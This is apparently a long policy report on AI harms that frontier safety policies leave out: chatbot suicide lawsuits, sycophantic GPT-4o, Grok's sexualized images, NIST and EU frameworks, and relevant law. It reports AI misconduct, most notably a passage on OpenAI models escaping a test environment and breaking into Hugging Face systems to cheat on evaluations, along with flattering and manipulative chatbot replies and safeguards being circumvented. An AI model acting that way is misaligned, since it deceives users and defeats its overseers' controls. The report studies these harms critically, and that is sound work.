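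In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in California over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and given him harmful information, and that OpenAI's automated monitoring had flagged hundreds of his messages for self-harm without anyone intervening. OpenAI denied causing his death. It said that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around its safeguards. OpenAI released the flattering update to GPT-4o two weeks after Adam died, so the update cannot have contributed to his death, though he had been using an earlier version of the model.

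These allegations are far more detailed than anything the courts had decided by early 2026. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, and declined at that stage to hold that a chatbot's output is protected speech. She left the question of whether the app had caused the death for trial. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms, so a jury never heard the evidence.

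Character.AI did not sign the Seoul commitments, and METR's comparison of twelve frontier safety policies does not include one from it. OpenAI did have a policy, and until April 2025 it listed persuasion, the category closest to this kind of harm. That category was therefore in force the whole time Adam Raine was using ChatGPT, but it did not prevent GPT-4o's release because OpenAI had rated the model "medium" for persuasion, a level at which it could be released.

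OpenAI gave the clearest indication of which check failed. On the day the Raines sued, it wrote that ChatGPT's safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, as the effects of safety training weaken. This general statement about the product does not establish what happened in any one case, but it means that a model could pass a test of single questions about suicide and still respond badly after weeks of conversation. Li and colleagues call this error trajectory neglect.

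The companies changed their products after the families sued. Character.AI first added smaller safety features, and in November 2025 it barred users under 18 from open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls and retrained its default model to handle distress better. Some US states have since passed laws on companion chatbots.

Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported. According to TechSpot, 42 state attorneys general moved to block the sale of its users' chats. In early December the company announced that a buyer had won the platform at auction for more than $32 million, subject to court approval. It says the service will continue and users' data will go to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of people under 18. Adults who confided in a chatbot would lose control over that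 private information, regardless of what the model can do.

### Design, behavior and access

The remedies are the best evidence that new dangerous abilities were not the main problem. OpenAI restored a version of GPT-4o that was only weeks older. X sharply reduced the number of images by charging for access, without making the model worse at editing photos. Character.AI changed who could hold an open-ended conversation, although no published evidence shows how much harm this prevented.

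These harms still required some ability from the models. Users would trust a chatbot less if it wrote clumsily, and fewer people would have asked one to edit photos if the results were unconvincing. But other tools could already make sexualized images of real people. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023. Grok made image editing free to anyone on a large social network, who could request it by writing a reply, and published the results automatically.

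How quickly companies responded depended largely on who could see the harm. ChatGPT's flattery was obvious to millions of people at once, and OpenAI began to correct it within three days. Grok's images were public, and X first restricted them eight days after the surge began. A teenager's conversations with a chatbot are private, so a parent may learn of them only after the child dies. Character.AI barred minors from open-ended chats 21 months after Sewell Setzer died and 13 months after his mother sued.

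A monitoring trigger could have shortened some of these delays. The Times identified the sexualized images using two AI models and purchased data, and xAI could have run a similar check on its own output every day. A rule that paused image editing when, say, 5% of a day's images were sexualized pictures of real people would probably have taken effect at once, since every sample put the share of sexualized or scantily dressed images at 41% or more. The Raines' allegations suggest that a trigger must also specify a response. If OpenAI's software did flag hundreds of their son's messages, then it detected the danger, but OpenAI lacked a rule about what to do next.

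The failures in these incidents were in ordinary product review, platform risk assessment and crisis safeguards, which developers and lawmakers rely on to deal with harms outside frontier safety policies. The incidents don't show that those policies failed to do what the companies promised. OpenAI did not claim in its framework to prevent flattery, nor did xAI claim in its own to protect people from altered photos.

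### How common such incidents are

Case reports are a poor guide to how often these harms occur because they are not a random sample. Journalists and lawyers choose cases with famous companies, sympathetic victims and written records. The Raines, for example, could base a complaint on their son's saved conversations. Other families may never suspect a chatbot because they don't open the chat history, and some may blame one for a death that had other causes.

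Large numbers of users make individual cases even harder to interpret. The World Health Organization puts the global suicide rate at about nine per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 out of 800 million chatbot users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Some of them would have talked to a chatbot shortly before they died. A few dozen lawsuits are therefore compatible with a serious problem, a small one, or even chatbots preventing more deaths than they cause.

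Cases where checks worked are even harder to count. When a company delays a model because testers find it manipulative, the public usually sees only a later launch or none. OpenAI told reporters about its pause on the Astra system in August 2026, but that pause concerned cyberattacks, for which its framework had a published threshold. Its promises after the GPT-4o withdrawal did not include disclosing which launches it blocks over behavior, so outsiders cannot tell how many flattering models it has stopped since then, if any.

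## Whether trustworthy AI frameworks cover these harms

GPT-4o's flattery, Grok's sexualized images and teenagers' dependence on companion chatbots didn't trigger any capability threshold, but each conflicts with a property that the European and American frameworks list. Altering a woman's photo without her consent violates her privacy, and a chatbot that praises every idea makes it harder for users to make informed decisions. However, listing a property doesn't make a company test for it, and a company that does test may still release a product that fails.

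How well a framework covers a harm therefore depends on four questions:

- Does the framework name the harm?
- Is there an agreed way to measure it?
- Must anyone run the test?
- Does a bad result stop or change a release?

OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons meets all four criteria fairly well, but the company chooses the tests and can change its commitment to withhold models that lack adequate safeguards.

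### Coverage of the five classes of harm

The table applies the four questions to three documents. The first is the expert group's list of seven requirements, as summarized in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The other two are the American framework of 2023 and its generative AI profile, the part of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) that covers systems such as chatbots and image generators. The profile lists 12 risks, links each to the framework's characteristics and suggests actions for managing it. The table's entries are judgments based on the documents' wording.

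| Harm | Named? | Agreed measure? | Must anyone run it? | Does a bad result stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Yes, in all three | Several in the profile, some of which conflict | No | Not specified |
| Loss of privacy | Yes, in all three | Tests in the profile, but no agreed score | No | Not specified |
| Manipulation | Partly, under several headings | No | No | Profile suggests a plan to halt, mainly relevant to disinformation |
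| Effects that build up across society | Yes, in broad terms | No | No | Not specified |
| Harms that depend on context | Yes, as a principle | Left to each organization | No | Profile suggests release thresholds, mainly relevant to false or dangerous content |

Trustworthy AI frameworks are voluntary, so they don't require anyone to run an assessment for any of these harms. In July 2020 the European expert group turned its requirements into a checklist, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI, which developers and deployers use to assess themselves. Some laws impose duties separately from these frameworks.

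The European guidelines might have gone further on releases. Klöver and Fanta reported in *No red lines* that industry representatives on the 52-member group removed its unalterable ethical principles. Such a principle would have worked somewhat like a threshold, ruling out a use without weighing it against other goals.

The American profile comes closer to a frontier safety policy. NIST suggests that organizations set minimum thresholds for "go/no-go" deployment decisions and plan how to halt a system whose risk is unacceptable. It labels each suggested action with the relevant risks. The action on thresholds has labels for weapons, dangerous or hateful content, and "confabulation" (false statements presented confidently). The action on halting has labels for weapons, information security and information integrity, which includes disinformation. Neither action has a label for bias, privacy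 or emotional dependence.

The profile's firmest advice about releases is thus partly about dangers that frontier safety policies already cover. But the labels are only a rough guide. The profile's main test for leaks of personal data has no privacy label either, and a company could apply a release threshold to bias.

The original framework similarly sets a stricter requirement for safety than for fairness. An organization should demonstrate that its system is safe and that the remaining risk is within its tolerance, but for fairness it need only evaluate the system and document the results. An employer that found its hiring tool favored one group could satisfy the fairness requirement by documenting the finding. If the employer had classed bias as a high-priority risk, NIST would also expect it to plan a response, but that response could be to accept the risk.

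### Bias and privacy

These two harms are the best covered, partly because NIST defines risk as the probability of an event combined with the size of its consequences. The definition sets no minimum size, so a small harm that happens often counts. The profile also concentrates on risks that already have evidence and leaves out speculative dangers from future systems.

For bias, the profile suggests question sets that test for stereotypes, field tests with different groups of users, and prompts that differ in one detail, much like a paired audit. It also recommends looking for features that could stand in for a person's group, and gives dialect as an example. An auditor who followed that advice might have found the dialect prejudice that Hofmann and colleagues measured.

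The profile offers several mathematical definitions of fairness, and they can conflict. Let A be a person's group, let Y be 1 if the person is qualified, and let D be 1 if the tool selects them.

- Demographic parity: the tool selects the same share of every group, so P(D = 1 | A) is equal across groups.
- Equal opportunity: it selects the same share of the qualified people in every group, so P(D = 1 | Y = 1, A) is equal.
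- Equalized odds: it meets the condition for equal opportunity and also selects the same share of the unqualified people in every group.

Suppose two groups each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 are qualified in the first group and 30 in the second. A tool that selected exactly the qualified people would satisfy equal opportunity and equalized odds. It would fail demographic parity, because it would select 50% of the first group and 30% of the second. To select 40% of each, it would have to reject ten qualified people from the first group and accept ten unqualified people from the second. Mathematics cannot settle which result is fairer, because that depends partly on why fewer people in the second group are qualified and on whether the employer ought to make up for it.

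People can also disagree about what to compare the tool with. Suppose human recruiters call back 10% of White applicants and 7% of Black applicants, and a model that replaces them calls back 12% and 10%. Black applicants do better than they did with human recruiters, but still worse than White applicants. NIST acknowledges that people disagree about such cases. Its own examples avoid the dispute because they only include people left worse off than they would have been without any AI, but this leaves out cases like this one.

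The profile's privacy risks include leaks, unauthorized use and de-anonymization. It also describes how a model can deduce sensitive facts by combining scattered information. Its suggested tests include trying to make a model repeat its training data or reveal personal details and locations. The profile puts prompt injection, which can make an agent leak files, under information security.

The profile covers linking anonymous accounts to real names less specifically. A company could complete the profile's suggested tests without giving its model a stranger's posts and asking who wrote them. A suitable test could follow the experiments by Lermen and colleagues and measure precision and recall, but the profile predates those experiments and sets no acceptable score for any privacy test.

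Researchers can supply some of the missing measures. In 2024, for example, the COMPL-AI project turned EU requirements into benchmarks. Benchmarks help with measurement, but developers still have to decide whether to run them and how to respond to a poor score.

### Manipulation and effects on society

Manipulation has no entry of its own on either list. Among the European requirements, it relates to human agency, because people should be able to make informed decisions, to transparency, because they should know that they are dealing with an AI system, and to safety if someone gets hurt. The American profile places disinformation campaigns under information integrity, and over-reliance and emotional entanglement under "human-AI configuration". One of its suggested actions is to check how a system handles requests for help with manipulation or extortion. This check addresses users with bad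 intentions and would not reveal a product that manipulates its own users.

A product can satisfy each of these headings and still manipulate people. A shopping assistant could disclose that it is an AI, injure nobody and make only true statements about each product, while steering customers toward the ones that earn the most. The e-book experiment by Salvi and colleagues showed how effective such steering can be.

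Effects that build up across society fall under societal well-being in the European list. According to the European Commission's summary, developers should carefully consider the social impact of their systems. The summary gives no measure for this, and it would be hard to tell when a developer had considered it carefully enough.

NIST's profile is more specific, distinguishing risks in a single system from those across an "ecosystem" of organizations, and abrupt harms from those that develop over long periods. It names overly uniform outputs, loss of trust in public institutions, and algorithmic monoculture, in which many institutions rely on the same model. It suggests that organizations might create special risk levels for monoculture. These descriptions match much of the theory of accumulative risk.

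But the profile acknowledges that current tests make it hard to estimate long-term or ecosystem-level effects precisely. Its suggestions are also for individual organizations, so a lender that followed all of them would still not know which applicants other lenders had refused.

### A companion chatbot under the NIST characteristics

Suppose an assessor evaluates a new companion chatbot against the framework's seven characteristics. The chatbot remembers what users tell it and has a warm personality. When users say goodbye, it often hints that it has one more thing to tell them.

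The assessor begins with validity and reliability, which depend on the system's intended use. If the company describes that use as companionship, long conversations look like a success, and the hints at the end make them longer. One check in the profile under this heading is to document where a product presents itself as human, for instance by mentioning its feelings. The assessor would therefore record the chatbot's claims to have missed the user, but the profile does not specify how many are too many.

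Safety testing would probably reveal more. The assessor would pose as users who mention suicide or have lost touch with reality, and look for dangerous replies. Single-message tests could miss the weakening of safeguards in long exchanges that OpenAI has acknowledged in ChatGPT.

For security and resilience, the assessor would check whether an attacker could steal conversation histories or take control of the chatbot. For privacy, the assessor would check how long the company keeps intimate messages, whether it trains on them, and who would receive them if the company were sold. Character.AI users faced the question of who would receive their messages when the company put its platform up for auction.

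Under accountability and transparency, the assessor would check whether users know they are talking to software and whether anyone handles their complaints. Explainability would be harder to judge. If a user asked why the chatbot keeps bringing up new subjects at bedtime, the true answer could be that the company used conversation length as a training signal, but the assessor would need the company's training records to confirm this. For fairness, the assessor could check whether the chatbot responds less helpfully when a distressed user writes in a different dialect.

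The assessor would finish with a useful list of faults, but it might not include the manipulative goodbyes, even though they are easy to test for. De Freitas and colleagues found such replies on five companion apps, where they made up an average of 37% of replies to a farewell. At that rate, ten goodbyes would have about a 99% chance of producing at least one (1 − 0.63¹⁰). But the seven characteristics include no instruction to test how an app replies to a goodbye.

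Growing attachment is harder to detect. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, it built up over four weeks of daily conversations, which is longer than many companies would want to delay a product. The profile describes a suitable method, field testing with large groups of users, but does not specify how long a test should last or how much attachment would be excessive.

It is also unclear who should look for attachment. NIST links human-AI configuration to six of the seven characteristics, all except security and resilience. If a company gave each characteristic to a different team, six teams would share responsibility for emotional dependence, and each might reasonably assume another was dealing with it.

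The profile does suggest that organizations consider emotional entanglement when they assign a system to a risk tier and when they retire a system, since users may be attached to it. It also recommends using structured public feedback in release decisions. Feedback may be a poor guide here, however, because participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues rated flattering replies higher.

### What developers and outsiders evaluate in practice

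To find out which of these properties people test and report, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, collected 186 reports that developers had published when they released a model. They added 248 sources that appeared after release, most of them by outside researchers. They looked for seven topics and scored the detail on each from 0 to 3:

- 0: the source reports no evaluation;
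- 1: it mentions the topic vaguely, for example by saying only that the developer checks for it;
- 2: it gives a concrete result but little about the method;
- 3: it gives enough detail for readers to understand the result and put it in context.

Developers' reports averaged 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third-party evaluations. The gap is partly due to how the researchers built the sample. A developer's report scored zero for each topic it left out, but the researchers found third-party evaluations by searching for each topic, so a third-party study of bias did not lose points for leaving out privacy.

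The share of reports that left a topic out is easier to interpret. In the table, an outside study that tested several models counts more than once.

| Topic | Developers' release reports with nothing on it | Third-party evaluations found |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive content, such as hate speech | 50% | 1,388 |
| Financial costs | 54% | 164 |
| Environmental costs | 59% | 154 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 65% | 386 |
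| Bias and stereotypes | 67% | 465 |
| Privacy | 83% | 162 |
| Working conditions of data labelers and content moderators | 92% | 0 |

The main problem was that two-thirds of the reports did not mention bias. Developers that did report on it usually gave real results, and their reports scored about 2.1, a figure calculated from the published averages.

Scores also varied widely between companies. Google's models averaged 2.0 for bias and 1.27 for privacy, while Anthropic's averaged 1.22 and 0.11. All three xAI models in the sample scored zero on every topic, including sensitive content. The researchers finished collecting reports in October 2025, about two months before people began using Grok to make millions of sexualized images.

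Reuel and colleagues conclude that reporting has declined, especially on bias and environmental costs. Meta covered bias in detail in its reports on early models but mentioned it only vaguely in the report on its latest model in the sample. The quarterly figures are less consistent. The average score for bias fell from 0.94 in early 2024 to 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025, then rose to 1.09 in the third quarter, its highest level since early 2023. Only 11 models came out in that quarter, so the rise could be temporary or the start of a recovery.

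In September 2025 the researchers also interviewed ten people at companies and nonprofits that develop models. One said that evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". They added that bias was not a priority and that the company played it down because of the political climate. Another said that businesses worry more about toxic content because it can damage their reputation, which may be why developers report on sensitive content most often.

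The interviews and scores suggest two separate reasons for the gaps. For privacy, developers lack reliable methods, so even a willing company would struggle. Developers know how to report energy use and emissions, because many did so in earlier years and then stopped. Better benchmarks could help with privacy, but they would not make companies report energy use and emissions.

These results cover what developers publish, and a developer may run tests that it doesn't publish. The scores measure how fully a source describes an evaluation, not how good the evaluation was. Reuel and colleagues limited the study to properties that developers can assess without knowing how people will use a model, so its seven topics exclude manipulation, emotional dependence and effects on society.

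### Whether deployers can fill the gaps

Defenders of these frameworks can reply that general lists were never meant to be complete. The European expert group wrote that organizations would have to adapt its guidelines to each application, and that policymakers should also explore rules for particular sectors. NIST likewise expects organizations to choose the actions that suit their uses. A single framework could hardly set an acceptable error rate for both meeting minutes and hospital discharge letters.

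This reply is convincing when an organization deploys a model for a known purpose. The profile warns that a false summary of a patient's records could lead a doctor to the wrong diagnosis. A hospital can measure how often that happens, have a pharmacist check each letter and stop using the system if errors remain too common. An employer can run a paired audit with the exact instructions its hiring tool uses. That would be more informative than the developer's test, since Karvonen and Marks found that adding a few details about a company could greatly increase a model's bias.

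Deployers still depend on what developers tell them. NIST suggests that deployers review the system cards of models they buy, but about five in six of the release reports that Reuel and colleagues examined contained nothing on privacy. NIST also suggests contract clauses that let customers evaluate a supplier's processes. A national hospital chain might be able to negotiate such a clause, but a dental practice that signs up online has to accept the standard terms.

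General-purpose assistants are a harder case because there is often no separate deployer between the developer and the user. OpenAI both develops and deploys ChatGPT, and its users decide what each conversation is for. A manager who pastes ten CVs into it and asks for the best three is using it as a hiring tool, though nobody has audited it for that use. The profile suggests re-evaluating a system when it moves into a new domain and setting up warnings to detect such moves, but an assistant may change domains several times in one conversation.

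Fairness is especially hard to judge without a context. Demographic parity requires a definite decision and a known group of people affected by it. Ranking CVs involves both, but advising someone on whether to leave their job does not, and the right advice may differ between two people for good reasons. OpenAI's test of first-person fairness partly avoids this problem by measuring how ChatGPT treats its users, but it covers only the manager who asks for the ranking and not the applicants.

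Developers can recover some of the missing context from their own records. Anthropic's study of Claude conversations showed which topics carry the most risk. A developer could choose the most common and most dangerous uses and assess each as a separate product, much as OpenAI did when it wrote tests for conversations about mental health. The frameworks could then be applied to a specific purpose and group of users. The developer would still choose which uses to assess, and would probably leave out rare ones. More than a billion people use ChatGPT every week, so a use that involved only one in 1,000 of them would still affect a million people.

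## Whether leaving these harms out is a defensible division of labor

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all say that other parts of the company deal with the harms their frontier safety policies leave out. A hospital's fire plan can leave out infections because someone else in the hospital tracks them, knows how to measure them and can close a ward. Handling catastrophic risks and everyday harms separately is reasonable under the same conditions. So far, research and law meet those conditions for some harms but not for others.

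### The case for separate treatment

Holden Karnofsky, who worked with METR to develop the idea of frontier safety policies, writes in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) that such policies suit dangers people can prevent in advance. Risks that build up over many small incidents may be too hard to foresee, and the best approach may be to watch for them and react.

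*A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) lists five criteria for choosing a capability threshold, and two of them would exclude most everyday harms. One requires a real chance of a catastrophe costing more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion, even after society has responded to the new ability. Karnofsky gives the example of a model that is very useful for fraud. Early cases might lead banks to invest in better detection, perhaps using the same AI, before the losses became enormous.

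The other criterion is that safeguards must be difficult to put in place. Protecting a model from theft by skilled hackers can take years of preparation, so a developer must commit to it early. If a fix is quick and cheap, Karnofsky sees no need for an elaborate commitment, because the developer can act as soon as the risk seems plausible. This reasoning excludes manipulative goodbyes from a frontier safety policy, but it also means that companion app developers have no excuse for keeping them, since they are easy to remove.

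These criteria don't exclude persuasion. One of Karnofsky's six candidate thresholds is a dramatic increase in the number of votes or other actions that a professional campaign can change per dollar. A cut-off based on effect size ignores how many people a model reaches, and measuring the effect per dollar would partly solve this problem.

Another reason for separation is that everyday problems could crowd out rare ones. Biased or manipulative products generate complaints, lawsuits and news stories, while an engineered pandemic generates none until it is too late to prevent. A team responsible for both might spend most of its time on the complaints. A separate policy reserves staff and testing time for dangers that have not yet harmed anyone. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday, defends this attention by arguing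 that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it.

Stopping a release is also a blunt response to a harm that the developer can correct later. In the earlier invented example, a chatbot's advice saved users $10 million a day, but a fault in it cost some of them $5 million a day. Suppose fixing the fault before release would delay the release by 30 days. Users would lose 30 × $10 million, or $300 million, in savings. If the developer instead released the model immediately and fixed it after T days, the fault would cost users $5 million × T. Immediate release would therefore be better if the fix came in under 60 days, at least if one person's savings can offset another's losses.

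The argument therefore depends on how quickly someone notices the harm. OpenAI began to correct GPT-4o's flattery within days, but Character.AI took 21 months to restrict minors' conversations after the death of Sewell Setzer, which no correction could reverse.

The two kinds of work also require different skills. A biologist who tests whether a model can help make a pathogen may know little about employment discrimination. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* argues that the expertise needed to reduce harm often lies outside the companies that develop models, and that evaluating models alone isn't enough. This supports giving hospitals, employers and regulators much of the work, but it doesn't show that they are already doing it.

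### Whether talk of catastrophe distracts from present harms

Critics of AI safety often argue the opposite, that talk of human extinction draws attention away from people AI is harming now. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, published as *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*.

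The researchers randomly assigned participants to read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read none. Participants then rated AI's ability to cause various outcomes. In some experiments, they also rated the outcomes' likelihood and impact.

Headlines about existential risk led participants to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The headlines did not lower ratings of AI's capacity to cause immediate harms, which rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment.

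The only sign of distraction came in the second experiment, where the headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of hypotheses tested, this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). There was no such drop in the third and largest experiment, where participants also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

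This is good evidence that reading about one danger does not make people care less about another. It is weak evidence about companies and governments, because the time an engineer spends on pandemics cannot also go to biased hiring. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the experiments leave open whether existential risk affects funding, expertise and regulators' priorities. It contrasts them with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can make documented harms less visible.

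Evidence for distraction within institutions is also thin. One version of the argument is that warnings of extinction create hype and investment, which draw attention away from real harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT caused both the investment and the warnings. It adds that companies are strongly concerned about immediate harms that affect their brands. That concern should protect people from harms that customers can see, such as offensive replies, but it does little for a job applicant who never learns that a model rejected them.

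Public concern may favor everyday harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a study of how to mobilize the public, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They report that concern about AI rises when messages deal with jobs, relationships and mental health. A company that followed only public pressure might therefore neglect the risk of biological weapons, which is a reason to give catastrophic risks their own policy.

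### What can fall between the two halves

A harm can end up being nobody's responsibility even when each decision to leave it to someone else is sensible. For example, a developer may leave biased hiring to employers, while employers may rely on the developer's tests. Bengio and colleagues leave fairness and privacy to other assessments, including those of a United Nations scientific panel. They also observe that frontier safety policies give less emphasis to some prominent risks, including unlawful surveillance and intimate images made without consent. Their report came out in February 2026, a few weeks after people used Grok to make millions of sexualized images.

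The team responsible for these harms may also be easy to cut. Lazar and Nelson (2023), in *AI safety on whose terms?*, noted that major AI companies were reportedly investing heavily in safety research while cutting "trust and safety" teams, which dealt with harms from existing systems. This shows that a company can truthfully say another team handles a harm and then shrink that team without breaking its frontier safety policy. It doesn't show that the cuts funded the research, since technology companies were laying off many kinds of staff at the time.

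Small harms can also have a higher expected cost than rare catastrophes. Suppose a model created a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a disaster costing $200 billion. The expected loss would be $200 million a year, about a ninth of the $1.8 billion a year from the chatbot's faulty advice. If the chance were one in 100, the expected loss would be $2 billion a year, slightly more than the advice costs. Nobody can estimate such a chance accurately enough to settle which risk deserves more money. Expected costs also leave out a good reason to give catastrophes extra weight: a society may not recover from them.

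Another objection concerns the word "safety". According to Wang's *Contesting AI Safety* (2024), the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights treated discrimination and bias as part of making systems safe. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) considers a similarly broad definition, which includes any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. It finds this definition in tension with how researchers and organizations often talk about the field, in terms of catastrophes from future systems.

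Defining safety narrowly does no damage if a well-funded team with another name handles the excluded harms. It matters when budgets, release decisions or legal powers depend on whether a problem counts as a safety problem. In OpenAI's review of the flattering GPT-4o update, for example, a failed safety test could have blocked the launch, but testers' unease about the model's behavior did not.

*Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) argues that treating risk as a property of a model leaves decisions about risk to developers and technical experts and pushes aside questions of rights, accountability and remedy. Its main example is an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get data that would help them cheat on evaluations. OpenAI later acknowledged that an internal team had seen an agent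 from the experiment reach the internet in May, although news coverage had described a rogue AI. An independent investigation described several human decisions that contributed to the incident, but treated governance as outside its scope.

The incident involved a danger that frontier safety policies do cover, so it is weak evidence about resources for work on bias or privacy. Domino and Weedon's point about remedy applies more directly to sub-threshold harms. A capability threshold is meant to prevent a disaster, and it does nothing for someone a model has already harmed. A rejected applicant, for example, needs an explanation, a correction and perhaps compensation, which a better threshold would not provide.

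### What researchers study

If separation worked well, researchers outside frontier safety would be studying how AI affects people in ordinary use. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) looked for such work in 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and six American universities. The researchers used a language model to identify 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and sort them by topic. They also searched the titles and abstracts of all 9,439 papers for words associated with high-risk uses and behavior, such as "hospital", "hiring" and "sycophancy".

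Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with these high-risk areas. After the researchers adjusted for shared authorship, they counted 6 company papers and 16 university papers on persuasion, sycophancy and similar behavior. None covered addiction or relationships with chatbots. Companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability overall (16%) than universities did (12%). Most of the companies' work concerned models before release.

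These figures probably understate what companies knew. A keyword search misses papers that use other terms, and the researchers excluded system cards, where developers report many of their tests for bias. The data also predate large studies by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on user distress, manipulation and disempowerment. Strauss and colleagues blame the gap partly on commercial incentives and partly on ideas about existential risk, but it is impossible to tell from a count of papers which mattered more.

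*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) covers a larger and more recent set of 69,290 papers from ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Language models classified 2,182 of the papers as AI safety and 4,226 as AI ethics, based on their titles and abstracts. The two groups of papers relied on different evidence.

| Evidence or method | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
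|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

Part of this difference comes from the definitions, because Silva used a narrow definition of safety based on frontier safety policies and generally counted work on social bias as ethics. The classifications are also imperfect. When a second model disagreed with the first, a human reviewer agreed with the original label in 96 of 131 cases.

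Paper counts are more useful for judging a division of labor. The percentages imply that about 440 ethics papers studied people, compared with about 24 safety papers. Researchers are therefore doing this work, though mostly under the label of ethics. Ethics research also grew as safety research expanded from 34 papers in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025. Ethics papers rose from 318 to 1,213 and remained between 5% and 7% of the total, although their share at the machine learning and language conferences fell to 4.2% in 2025.

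Catastrophic risks did not dominate published safety research, at least at these conferences. Only 28 safety papers, or 1.3%, focused on biological risks, tests of dangerous capabilities, deceptive models or methods for controlling them. Much of the work on these topics appears in company and government reports, which Silva did not count.

Silva's findings also suggest a drawback of keeping the fields separate. Several papers found that safety measures, such as filters for toxic language, harmed speakers of African American English, but presented this as an ethics problem. Of 254 papers focused on race, only three described the harm in safety terms. A safety team that read only safety research could easily miss the harm its own filter caused.

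Outside researchers also need better access to records of real use. Strauss and colleagues propose several levels of access to privacy-protected data. Verified academics would get limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand what they needed. Companies would get some legal protection in return, because the records could be used against them in court.

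### What the law covers

Laws against discrimination apply to an employer whether a manager or a model ranks the applicants. Privacy and consumer laws also cover many products that use AI. Courts can use these laws to award compensation, which no frontier safety policy offers. But people usually have to know they were harmed before they can sue, and rejected applicants seldom know whether they were discriminated against.

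The EU's AI Act is meant to prevent such harms before they reach a court. Providers of systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and education, will have to manage risks, check their data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027. The Act's rules for general-purpose models, which include duties on the most severe risks, have applied since August 2025. For now, therefore, model developers have firmer duties under EU law on weapons and loss of control than makers of hiring tools have on bias.

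The AI Act has also banned some manipulative AI since February 2025, but only when the manipulation causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A shopping assistant that persuades someone to buy a slightly worse book is probably still legal.

California has separate laws for frontier AI and companion chatbots, Senate Bill 53 and Senate Bill 243 respectively. Both took effect on 1 January 2026. The California Legislature (2025) described the purpose of Senate Bill 243 as addressing "emotional manipulation risks", particularly in how chatbots respond to users who mention suicide or self-harm.

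California's SB 243 requires operators to disclose that a companion chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think it was human. Operators must also have procedures to prevent harmful content about suicide and report to the state every year, as Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) explains. The reporting duty begins on 1 July 2027, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Law on Companion Chatbots (SB 243) enters into force with grace period*. The law includes extra protections for minors and lets injured people sue. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* says this right to sue could lead to significant damage claims.

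In September 2026 California went further with Senate Bill 1119, named after Adam Raine. The law limits how long minors can use chatbots, requires safety plans and makes operators alert parents when a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). Companies that fail to act could be liable. The duty to alert parents requires a specific response to a warning sign, which the Raines alleged was missing in their son's case. OpenAI supported the law.

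In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and asked advisers to draft a federal law that would override many of them. He criticized a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination in the order, but said the draft should not override state protections for children. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California passed its newest chatbot law nine months later. But the order leaves state laws on bias more exposed than those on children's chatbots.

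### Five conditions for a sound division

No standard test exists for whether a developer has divided this work responsibly. The five conditions below are a proposal and do not come from any policy or law:

- a named owner: a particular team, company or public body is responsible for the harm;
- a suitable measure: the owner uses a test that could detect it, such as a trial lasting weeks for emotional dependence;
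- power to act: the owner can delay, change or withdraw the product after a bad result;
- a route for escalation: if the harm proves larger than expected, the finding reaches senior decision-makers, the frontier safety team or a regulator;
- public reporting: outsiders can see the results and what the owner did about them.

A frontier safety policy would not automatically pass this test. OpenAI and the Financial Times disagree about whether the team that assessed catastrophic risks still exists, so it can be unclear whether even a team named as responsible is still there.

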